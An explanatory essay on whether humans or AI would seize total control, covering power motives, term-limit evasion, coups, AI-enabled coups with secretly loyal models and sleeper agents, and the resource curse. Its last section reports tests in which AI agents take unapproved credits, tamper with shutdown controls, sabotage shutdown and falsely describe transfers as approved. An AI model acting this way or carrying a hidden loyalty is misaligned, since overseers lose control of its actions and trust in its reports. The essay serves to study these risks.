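Nobody knows what share of people would seize the world if they could, because nobody has had the chance. The closest evidence comes from psychologists, who have studied what people want and how they feel when they get it, and from political scientists, who have recorded what presidents do when the law requires them to leave office.

The desire for power covers several different desires. Suppose a surgeon applies to run her hospital. She may want her colleagues' admiration, the director's salary, the authority to give orders to the other surgeons, or freedom from taking orders herself. A successful private practice might also give her the admiration, the money and the freedom from orders. Only the wish to give orders is directly a wish for what Bales calls power-over.

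### Admiration and freedom

The evidence that people want status is strong. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland reviewed research from many fields in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015) and concluded that the evidence supports treating the desire for status as a basic motive. People's self-esteem, well-being and physical health appear to depend on how much status others give them.

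Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives, and distinguish it from power and financial success. A retired judge may have a lot of status and no power, while a prison guard may have power but little respect.

Someone who wants status in this sense has a reason to leave other people free to withhold deference, because it has to be voluntary. However, he may be content with deference that convincingly looks voluntary even if it isn't.

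Status can still set people against one another. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment with 226 participants, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If most people are like this, economic growth can't give all of them the status they want, even if it makes them all richer. But the best player in a chess club may have all the status she wants without controlling anyone, and a town has room for many clubs. So very few people might want to govern even if nearly everyone wants to be admired.

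A wish to be free of other people's control seems to explain much of the desire for power. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, psychologists distinguished between experiencing power as influence over others and experiencing it as autonomy, or freedom from others' influence. The more people experienced power as autonomy, the more they wanted it, but experiencing it as influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy also reduced their desire for more power, while gaining influence did not.

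*Power and Choice* suggests this may be because power over others and freedom to choose both give people a sense of personal control, so someone who lacks one will want more of the other. An office worker might want a promotion mainly because she can't choose her own hours, and lose interest in it if the firm let everyone choose theirs.

These findings count against the idea that most people have an unlimited desire to dominate others. If they want autonomy, a fairly modest amount of power may be enough. But powerful jobs usually bring both autonomy and influence, so a person who wants only autonomy will often end up in charge of others.

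How much power people need to feel free also depends on what they fear. The surgeon can be free in her own practice, but a president who expects his successor to put him on trial may feel free only if he stays in office for life. Hobbes's point about insecure kings therefore applies even to people who don't enjoy giving orders.

Economics experiments have found that people value the right to make a decision even when it earns them no extra money. Economists have paid less attention to the appeal of deciding what happens to other people, which matters more for a human takeover. Some of that appeal may be benevolent. People in these experiments often care how much others receive, so someone who thinks a division is unfair may want the power to change it.

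### How much money would be enough

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested whether people's desire for wealth has a limit. They asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life".

Answers to a question like this could reflect what people are willing to do for money as well as how much they want, because the thought of a fortune may bring to mind long hours, risky investments or crime (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The researchers therefore asked people to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. Each had the same chance of being won, and a larger prize cost nothing extra. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

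Most people still turned down the $100 billion. Under 25% chose it overall, and the share ranged from 8% to 39% between countries, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. In 86% of the countries, a majority thought $10 million or less would be enough. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less.

This is good evidence that many people's personal wants have a limit, since they passed up money they could have had for nothing. It is weaker evidence about ambition, because the question was about the respondent's own ideal life, and someone who needs only $10 million to live well might want far more to cure malaria or win a war. The prize was also imaginary, and people might behave differently if the money were within reach.

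The people who wanted as much as possible tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others. But when Bain and his colleague asked people to rank their values, those who chose the top prize ranked helping others no higher than the rest did. People's plans to use a fortune generously are therefore weak evidence of what they care about, and the same may be true of plans to use power generously.

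Culture seems to matter too. Almost 40% of the Indonesian sample chose the top prize, compared with less than 20% in the United Kingdom. The choice was more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and emphasize group life more. So there may be no single human level of ambition to compare with an AI's.

Some economists objected that wants grow as people satisfy them. A man who would be content with $10 million today might want a yacht once his new neighbours have one. According to CUSP, these critics pointed to papers by the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues, based on a large US study that ran from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that those papers relied on highly selective parts of the data, and they analyse the full sample of 11,865 people instead.

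This exchange is about how wants change over time, so it doesn't repeat the lottery or confirm its result. But the objection matters to anyone who hopes that a human ruler would soon be satisfied. If new wants keep replacing old ones, the amount a person would choose before taking power is weak evidence of what they would want afterwards.

### Presidents who are due to leave

Term limits test what people do with power they already have. A constitution that allows a president one or two terms sets a date by which he must hand over an office he could perhaps keep.

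*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers every country that has had presidential term limits since 2000, apart from a few very small or unusual cases. There were 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to expire, and on 60 of them (about 26%) someone tried to get round the limit. Six of these attempts were for the benefit of a past or future president, and the other 54 were by incumbents for themselves.

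A leader can appear more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, whose term was due to end in 2006, secured a constitutional amendment that gave him four more years, but failed to get another extension in 2010.

Versteeg and colleagues also give a higher figure, counting only incumbents who reached the end of their permitted time in office. About a third of them tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did.

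They sorted the attempts by the main method:

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| **Amend the constitution** | 40 | 25 |
| **Write a new constitution and start counting terms again** | 5 | 5 |
| **Have the courts reinterpret the limit** | 6 | 5 |
| **Hand over to a successor whom the president controls** | 6 | 2 |
| **Delay the election** | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 |

Presidents preferred to change the constitution, since an amendment makes what looked like an abuse constitutional. Nobody in the data simply ignored the constitution.

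Some of them had a lot of support. In Rwanda, which had about six million voters, 3.6 million people signed petitions for Paul Kagame to run again. According to official results, 98.9% of voters then approved an amendment that could keep him in office until 2034. Paul Biya of Cameroon faced more opposition in 2008, but his amendment also passed. Opposition legislators walked out of parliament, and protests turned into riots. Biya used force against the rioters, and dozens of people died.

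Popular resistance was the usual reason attempts failed. Protesters in Paraguay and Burkina Faso set fire to their parliaments. Only one national court, Colombia's Constitutional Court, stopped an attempt, while courts helped the president in about 30% of the successful ones.

The pattern has continued since Versteeg and colleagues collected their data. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), leaders in 14 African countries have evaded term limits to stay in power beyond two terms. Respect for the limits grew there between 2000 and 2015, then declined. This is probably because presidents came to think they could get away with more, not because they became more ambitious.

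### Why staying in office is much less than total control

Presidents who overstay want more time in a job they already have. Even if they succeed, they rule one country, and most still deal with a legislature, neighbouring states and some kind of opposition. Total control over humanity would mean taking power from billions of people they had never ruled, and making sure nobody could ever take it back.

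Their motives may also be fairly ordinary. A president may believe the country needs him, and a majority of voters may agree. In South Korea, many people think a single five-year term is too short to govern well, and none of the numerous proposals to change it would let the incumbent serve again. Other presidents may fear what will happen to them after they leave office. Biya's amendments protected the president from impeachment for almost anything he did.

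A president could want a third term for any of these reasons and still be horrified by the idea of ruling the world through an AI. So 26% probably overestimates the share of presidents who would accept total control.

But some presidents who left on time might have accepted it. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to overstay and said he never tried because he knew it wouldn't work. Versteeg and colleagues don't count him among the 60, but they do count Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who backed an amendment and dropped it the day before it was due to reach parliament because he realised it might lose.

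The figure thus depends on both what presidents want and how they rate their chances, and an AI that improved those chances would raise it. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share who would take absolute power, but it does show that many people with great power are unwilling to give it up when the rules say they must, even after holding it for years.

Overstaying can also lead to greater control. Versteeg and colleagues point out that a president who stays long enough can fill the courts and government agencies with loyal appointees, until the whole state works for him. He may not have planned this when he asked for one more term.

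### Illegal seizures of power

Some sitting leaders go further and stage a self-coup, in which they suddenly and illegally weaken the institutions that limit their power, for example by closing parliament. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022.

Researchers writing in Asia Times count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 in a separate dataset, including the attempt in South Korea in December 2024. They exclude Evo Morales of Bolivia because in 2017 the courts allowed him to stay in office longer. Versteeg and colleagues consider such rulings a standard way to evade a term limit. A president with friendly judges can therefore take more power without appearing in the data on self-coups.

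The broadest count, in *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023), covers leaders who expanded their power in democracies and autocracies. It lists 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Of these, 216 were by leaders who had already carried out at least one.

These repeated takeovers are hard to reconcile with the finding that autonomy satisfies people's desire for power. The leaders may have been unusual people who always wanted more, or each takeover may have made them new enemies, so that they never felt safe enough to stop. A secure ruler with an obedient AI would be more worrying if the first explanation is right, but the counts don't show which one is.

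Leaders also face rivals who want their jobs. The political scientists Powell and Thyne track attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive illegally, and their data include one in Niger on 29 August 2026. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also records plots that never went ahead. An earlier version listed 1,000 events from 1945 to 2023: 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. About 56% of the attempted coups succeeded.

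Totals like these depend on how hard researchers look. The Cline Center added 94 events in January 2025 and 67 in February 2026. It found 47 of those 67 by checking another team's dataset.

The larger problem is that these totals don't include the people who could have attempted a takeover and didn't. A thousand coups and conspiracies would be a lot if there had been two thousand opportunities, but very few if there had been a million. The data on term limits are more useful because they include the presidents who left office when they reached the limit.

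Coups also have different aims. One general may want to rule for life, while another wants to remove a murderous dictator and hold elections. Both coups are seizures of power, but only the first is much like the head of state who uses a military AI to gain lasting control.

### Who reaches the top

Presidents and generals are not a random sample of humanity. People who want power badly will presumably try harder to get it, and some of the traits that help them win may be ones we would least want in a ruler.

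Three traits cause particular concern. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of remorse, often with impulsiveness. Dominance here means a tendency to get one's way by intimidating people.

Power-seekers with different personality traits wouldn't all cause the same kind of catastrophe. A narcissist needs a living audience, unlike someone who is merely callous. But a callous person may also be impulsive, which could ruin a plan that takes years.

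Traits such as narcissism and callousness might help a career. A narcissist may seem confident in an interview, and a callous manager may find it easy to fire a friend. But people also gain rank through a good reputation, because groups like to follow those who are useful to them. A bully may frighten his colleagues into obeying him, or nobody may want to work with him. The traits could help a career in an army where officers can't leave, but hurt it in a political party where members can.

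Good evidence about heads of state is hard to get because few will take a personality test. Researchers can test business managers instead, but most managers face competitors and a board, and none can have anyone arrested. Experts can rate politicians from their biographies, but an expert who knows that a president had his rivals shot will probably rate him as callous for that reason, so the rating can't help explain the shootings. Self-report questionnaires are less reliable if the trait they measure makes people more willing to lie.

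Even an accurate survey that found many callous people in high office wouldn't prove that callous people are more likely to get there, because power may have changed them once they were there. Researchers would need to test people early in their careers and follow them for decades, and very few of those people would become president.

The data on term limits are easy to misread for similar reasons. Leaders who first came to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts to overstay, so elections clearly don't keep such people out. But this doesn't mean that voters prefer them, because most presidents with term limits may have come to power the same way. Versteeg and colleagues also report that all the leaders who tried to overstay were men, which means little without knowing how many of the other presidents were women.

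### How a small difference can grow

Selection could matter even if leaders look much like everyone else on average. Suppose the desire to dominate follows a bell curve, and leaders score half a standard deviation higher on average than the public. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and half of one is a modest difference, so about 31% of leaders would still score below the public's average.

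Now suppose that only people at least three standard deviations above the public's average would seize total control. They would make up about one in 740 of the public but one in 160 leaders, a share more than four times as large. A study that compared only averages could show a small difference without revealing this larger one.

An advantage can also compound over a career. If a politician has to win six contests to become president, and a ruthless candidate is 1.5 times as likely as any other to win each one, the ruthless candidate is 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as likely to win all six. If 1% of those who entered politics were ruthless, about 10% of presidents would be. Herd's upper figure for a horrible outcome is based on roughly this overrepresentation of malevolent people.

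The result depends heavily on whether ruthlessness helps or hurts at each stage. If it helped in three of the contests and did equal harm in the other three, the share would still be 1% at the end. Voters, party members and journalists can all create contests in which ruthlessness hurts. A company's founder may never face one, since nobody has to elect him.

### When a minority is enough

The critics' claim that many people want more power is true of status and of freedom from others' control. It is less true of wealth, since most people turned down the largest free prize. There is no direct evidence that many people want total control over others. But the critics' argument doesn't require many such people if those who do want it are likely to reach the few positions that matter.

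Suppose five directors run the company with the most powerful AI in the world, and any one of them could use it to seize control. If selection raised each director's chance of doing so from 1% to 10%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do it would rise from about 5% to about 41%.

The number of people who have to agree matters even more. If the AI accepted such an order only when three directors gave it together, and each director still had a 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least three were willing would be less than 1%. The directors would be nearly fifty times less likely to take power, even though they wanted it just as much.

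That protection depends on the directors being independent. If the chief executive chose the other four for their loyalty to him, they might all agree whenever he did, and the chance would go back to about 10%.

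## What changes when a ruler no longer needs other people

If company directors agreed to seize power with an AI today, they would still need thousands of people to control the streets, run the ministries and keep the electricity on, and any of those people might refuse. Needing other people has also given rulers a reason to keep their subjects alive and fit to work. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and labourers, more people would be able to seize power, and those who did would have less reason to look after everyone else.

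### Two coups that ran out of helpers

In March 1920 a brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as head of government. The elected ministers fled. Kapp had enough soldiers to hold the capital, but senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off transport, gas and water. He gave up after four days.

The Soviet hardliners who tried to take over in August 1991 lacked reliable soldiers. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they held President Gorbachev at his holiday home. But officers of an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and a large crowd were holding out. The coup collapsed on its third day.

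Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects his colleagues to refuse has little reason to join a plot that will probably put him in prison.

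Plotters also need secrecy. If a coup needs 40 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them reports it is only about 13%. A plotter who could replace the 40 officers with obedient machines wouldn't have this problem.

### How AI could replace the helpers

Forethought considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks like designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought's three main concerns are AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

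Open loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

Secret loyalty would probably start inside an AI company. A chief executive could replace his engineers with obedient AIs and tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would then build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on, until one of the models was running the army's drones. The army might fail to detect the loyalty even if it tested the drones carefully.

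Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought said in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover. Putting a secret loyalty into a well-known model would also have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. But if AIs did that work, there might be no human engineers involved who could notice it.

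Exclusive access to advanced AI would be dangerous even if the army used no AI. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI, if the AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. An executive who controlled the copies could use them to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a political campaign, and nobody outside the company would have comparable help.

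Plotters might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. After an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AIs. He might then need nobody, whereas Kapp would have needed clerks and railway workers even if he had survived the strike.

These are scenarios rather than predictions. They all require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also require institutions to give such AI important jobs. But they show how a person with ordinary political ambitions could attempt something that was previously impossible.

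The plotter would also lose the people who might have warned him about the AI. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with an AI that is only pretending to be loyal, and rule until the AI takes over. Such a catastrophe would be hard to blame on either people or AI, because it would have begun with human ambition but the AI's goals would have determined the outcome.

### Whether rival owners would be a check

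If several companies and governments had equally capable AI, they could stop one another from taking over. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who expect this balance not to last. They think whoever first automates AI research will improve their AI so quickly that nobody can catch up, and could then use it to disable their rivals' defences with little loss to themselves.

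A small lead in AI could be enough to give one group a large advantage over its rivals. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements in the first four months after full automation would equal three years of recent AI progress. In that case, a rival four months behind would be roughly like someone using GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent paragraph, against someone using ChatGPT.

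Amadori and colleagues also discuss others who expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone such a decisive advantage. They classify these opinions but don't test them, so their paper doesn't establish how long rivals would remain a check.

Forethought gives reasons why the number of leading developers might grow. Only four groups appeared among the developers of the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020, but more than twenty have appeared since. Thieves might steal a leading model, and latecomers can copy earlier achievements cheaply. The cost of developing a leading model has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to match any level of performance has fallen by two-thirds a year. If a leading model cost $100 million and computing prices stayed the same, a rival could match it a year later for about $33 million. By then the new leader would have spent $250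 million on a better model.

Forethought thinks the forces that reduce the number of developers are stronger. Even if Forethought is wrong, a foreign rival might stop a ruler from conquering the world but not help the people he already rules. If a few such rulers divided the world, nearly everyone could permanently lose their say in how they are governed.

### Dividing control

People could also divide control of the AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats human takeover as a separate danger from AI takeover. It proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to the most capable AI. Agreements to share power would have to come before AI begins to accelerate its own development. Forethought adds that even powerful leaders have a reason to support safeguards while they don't know who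 will be able to seize power.

In an army, different groups of robots could answer to different officers, or a large force could be set up to act only when several officials approve the order. Forethought also suggests buying AI from several suppliers and fitting the weapons with a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's training. But if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their weapons, that company might be able to put a secret loyalty into all the weapons.

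A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but they may still be useful. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana seems to have been one, since he wanted to stay in office beyond his term but thought he would fail.

Dividing control doesn't guarantee that anyone will use their share as a check. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studied six AI systems that governments use, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found that systems divided among many organisations could also support authoritarian practices, because responsibility was so spread out that nobody had to answer for the result. In some cases, the people assigned to check the AI didn't follow the rules for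 doing so.

Sania and colleagues relied on public information about systems that are often secret, and six cases are too few to establish how common these failures are. But they point to a change that has already begun, as AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people, besides its many informers, in a country of 16 million. A government that could do the same work with software would have far fewer employees who might leak its plans or refuse to help.

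### AI that says no

An AI could refuse to take part in a coup, as the Soviet officers did. Forethought recommends training AIs to follow the law, refuse to help with secret loyalties, and alert several independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup.

Human soldiers each decide whether to obey, but an army run by copies of one AI would probably obey or refuse as a whole. If the AI refused reliably, it could protect people better than any human army does. But if its training contained a flaw that the head of state could exploit, every unit might obey him at once.

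It is also hard to specify when the AI should refuse. During a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Some steps towards a coup, such as lobbying to weaken a rival, may be legal, and a leader could have another AI write a convincing justification for the rest. If the army lets a committee settle unclear cases, the committee members could use the AI to stage a coup themselves.

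Developers would also have to make the AI refuse a president's illegal orders while still letting developers correct its goals. Tests can show whether existing models refuse such orders in simulated cases, but not whether a president could have the refusal trained out.

### Why rulers provide for the people they need

The number of helpers a ruler needs may also affect how he treats everyone else. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and their colleagues assume that rulers want to stay in power, and ask how many supporters they need to do so. A ruler who needs only a few can buy their loyalty with money and privileges. One who needs millions can't give each of them much, so he does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as clean water and safe streets.

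Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend, and could divide it among his supporters or build a water system worth $20 to every citizen. If he needs the support of 1,000 generals and ministers, he can give each of them $1 million, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs 100 million voters, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the water. He should switch from cash to water when he needs more than 50 million supporters, whether or not he cares about anyone's health.

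*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that rulers and large companies look after people mainly because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes its citizens' work, for example, gains when they are educated, healthy and free to start businesses.

Technology has previously changed how many people rulers need. Drago and Laine cite research on the Bronze and Iron Ages. Bronze weapons were effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Robot soldiers could reverse this change by making it possible to have a large army with few people in it.

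If a ruler needed no supporters, neither the cash nor the water would help him stay in power. Under the theory, he would then have no political reason to be generous or cruel. His treatment of his subjects would depend on what he happened to want, which is why people who compare takeovers argue so much about a secure ruler's character.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money by selling oil or minerals rather than by taxing ordinary people's work. This often takes a fairly small workforce. Countries rich in such resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but in 2024 nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

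But oil money doesn't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two countries that each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when autocrats came to power who went on to rule for decades.

In Oman, Sultan Qaboos quickly expanded public services. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang and a small circle around him kept control of the money. Infant mortality there fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained in abject poverty.

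Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to provide little for their subjects unless they face a serious threat. They argue that most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, built welfare states because of the danger of revolt. Oman's sultan still needed his subjects not to rebel, even if he may not have needed their taxes.

Norway is another exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, so its leaders still needed votes even when they didn't need voters' taxes. Research cited by Drago and Laine found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

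These cases suggest that people can do well without being economically useful if they have some other hold over their rulers. But a comparison of two countries can't prove this. Qaboos and Obiang may have wanted different things, and nobody can know how Qaboos would have ruled Oman without the threat of revolt.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentives to provide for people even more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to run its army, its offices and its ports, but AI and robots could do all this work. Oil also runs out, or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other jobs. Saudi Arabia, for example, is trying to develop other industries. AI wouldn't run out, and it would keep improving.

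A common reply is that people will always want humans to do certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer a human teacher, but ask why a government would pay for schools if it gained nothing from educated citizens. Parents might not be able to pay either, because they would have lost their jobs.

Competition between countries could make matters worse. A government that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more computers. Even leaders who wanted to be generous might therefore feel they couldn't afford the payments, at least until one country was too strong for the others to threaten.

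Revolt would also be a much weaker threat, since a ruler with AI surveillance could discover most plots early. Drago and Laine doubt that concessions won by threats would last, since a ruler could withdraw them once he felt safe. The sultan's reason for building hospitals would then disappear.

Drago and Laine don't think this future is inevitable. They accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives. Their best case is a rich, unequal version of Norway where everyone has a high standard of living. But people could count on that only while they could vote out a government that took it away. A coup would remove that power when they had little else to bargain with.

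### When rulers killed people they needed

It would be too hopeful to conclude that people are safe as long as their ruler needs them. Some of the worst mass deaths in history happened under rulers who depended on their victims' work. Most of the figures for these events are contested, often because nobody counted the population beforehand:

| | Estimated deaths | Share of the population | Main causes |
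|---|---|---|---|
| **Leopold II's Congo, 1885–1908** | About 1 to 10 million, including births that never happened | About a tenth to a half | Forced rubber collection, hunger and disease |
| **Soviet famine, 1932–33** | 5 to 8 million | About 3% to 5% | Seizure of grain and forced collective farming |
| **Nazi murder of Europe's Jews, 1941–45** | About 6 million | About two-thirds of Europe's Jews | Ideology, during a war of conquest |
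| **Famine under Mao, 1959–61** | 15 to 45 million | About 2% to 7% | False harvest reports, seizure of grain and refusal to change policy |
| **Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–79** | 1.5 to 2 million | About a fifth to a quarter | Ideology, through executions, forced labour and hunger |

By a common estimate, the famine under Mao killed 30 million people, more than the other four combined, even using the highest estimates for those four. Cambodia and perhaps the Congo lost a much larger share of their populations. War killed on a similar scale, though many of the dead were other rulers' subjects. The Soviet Union alone lost about 27 million people in the Second World War.

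Adding up the deaths by cause would give a false impression of precision. The Soviet famine, for example, belongs under both extraction and mismanagement, because the government took grain to pay for industry while its farming policy was wrecking the harvest. In Cambodia, the regime drove people out of the cities for ideological reasons, but many of them then died of hunger or exhaustion in the fields.

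Leopold ruled the Congo as a private possession and made a fortune from its rubber. His agents set quotas for villages, and when villages fell short, they took hostages, burned houses and killed people. Hunger and disease spread as people fled or had no time to grow food. The highest estimates of the population loss are based on a starting population of about 20 million that fell by half. Lower estimates start from a much smaller population, and nobody can be sure which is right because there was no early census.

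cousin_it used Leopold as evidence that a larger difference in power makes rulers crueller. Bueno de Mesquita's theory offers a slightly different explanation of why the same man was a fairly good king in Belgium. There he needed the support of a parliament, while in the Congo he needed only armed men who could force others to work. Needing people's labour didn't make him treat them well, because they had no safe way to withhold it.

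The famine in China happened under a government that needed peasants to feed the cities. Mao's officials competed to report record harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on these false figures. This left many villages with too little to eat, while the country kept exporting food. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics, and the famine got worse.

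### How AI might change the causes

If Herd is right that a ruler with a superintelligent AI wouldn't need to exploit anyone, the ruler would lose a common reason for working people to death, along with a reason to feed them. War might also kill fewer people if nobody could threaten the ruler, although the struggle to reach that position could be extremely dangerous.

An honest AI adviser might also prevent some famines, for example by measuring harvests from satellite images. But Mao punished Peng for warning him, so better information would have helped only if Mao had been willing to act on it.

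Ideological killing is more worrying, because AI could remove several practical obstacles to it while leaving the motive in place. The Nazis needed railway workers, clerks and guards to carry out their murders, and the SS turned to gas partly because shooting civilians distressed the men who did it. Machines would not feel that distress. The Khmer Rouge ruined their own workforce and then lost a war to Vietnam, but a regime with an AI economy and army could kill as many people without becoming weaker.

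AI seems most likely to prevent deaths caused by greed and ignorance, but it could make it easier to cause deaths out of hatred or through a plan to remake society. This offers little reassurance to people who expect the winner of a power struggle to be vengeful or fanatical.

### Why history can't settle the question

No ruler has ever been both secure and independent of other people's labour. Kings with safe thrones still needed peasants and soldiers. Obiang needed few of his citizens' taxes, but he depended on his security forces, and he had come to power by overthrowing his uncle. We therefore can't separate the effects of security and independence by studying past rulers.

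The cases in the table are also among the worst in history, so we can't use them to estimate how often a ruler with total control would kill on that scale. Most autocrats have killed far fewer people, but we don't know how many held back because they needed workers or feared a revolt, and how many had no wish to kill.

The same problem affects the argument that human rulers are unlikely to cause extinction because they want living subjects. None of the rulers in the table tried to kill everyone he ruled, but all of them needed people to grow their food, guard their palaces and fight their wars. We therefore can't tell whether a wish for human company or admiration would have been enough on its own to stop them.

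## How current AI systems act when power is at stake

No ruler has ever had an obedient superintelligent AI, but researchers can observe how today's AIs behave when power is at stake. In some tests from 2025 and 2026, an AI could finish its task by taking money, access or running time that it has no right to. In others, a person asks an AI for help taking power from someone else.

Tests of an AI's own conduct are evidence about AI takeover, while tests of what it will do for other people are evidence about human takeover. An AI could do well in one kind of test and badly in the other. For example, an AI that never breaks a rule to finish its own work might still help a minister rig an election.

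### Taking shortcuts to finish a task

80,000 Hours describes an AI built for scientific research that tried to edit the code limiting its running time. More time would have helped its research, but a single case isn't enough to show that this was why it tried to edit the code.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, investigated the reason by giving ten language models office work on a computer. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands and edit files over many steps. In one of the seven tasks, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could cut costs or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to finish some analyses before its computer shut down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls.

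The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, three times for each model, making 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. These are the results for six of the conditions, with counts worked out from the published rates:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
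| **Rules forbid the shortcut** | 4 |
| **Rules forbid it, and the prompt calls success critical** | 4 |
| **Rules are vague** | 14 |
| **Rules allow it, and it helps with the task** | 17 |
| **Rules allow it, but it doesn't help** | 1 |
| **Rules forbid it, and the official route doesn't work** | 37 |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it 17 times if it helped and once if it didn't. This is good evidence that they took it partly because it was useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. The agents also took forbidden shortcuts about nine times as often when they could not finish honestly, although even then they avoided them in more than four out of five runs.

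In one budget task that could not be completed honestly, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished.

Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first. Some then gave false accounts of what they had done, such as describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

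In March 2026, Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and their colleagues also found rates of scheming close to zero when they gave agents chances to gain resources, protect themselves or protect their goals in four realistic settings. The exception was a rate of 3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Instructions written to make an agent more independent and goal-directed could raise the rate sharply, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

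### Whether unclear instructions explain resistance to shutdown

There is a dispute about how much the prompt influenced models' behaviour in a test by Palisade Research. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) blame unclear instructions, rather than a survival drive, for this resistance to shutdown. They and their Google DeepMind colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test. The model treated the maths as its main goal and often took the shutdown warning for part of a puzzle. It stopped resisting when the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the same instructions worked on o3 and another OpenAI model.

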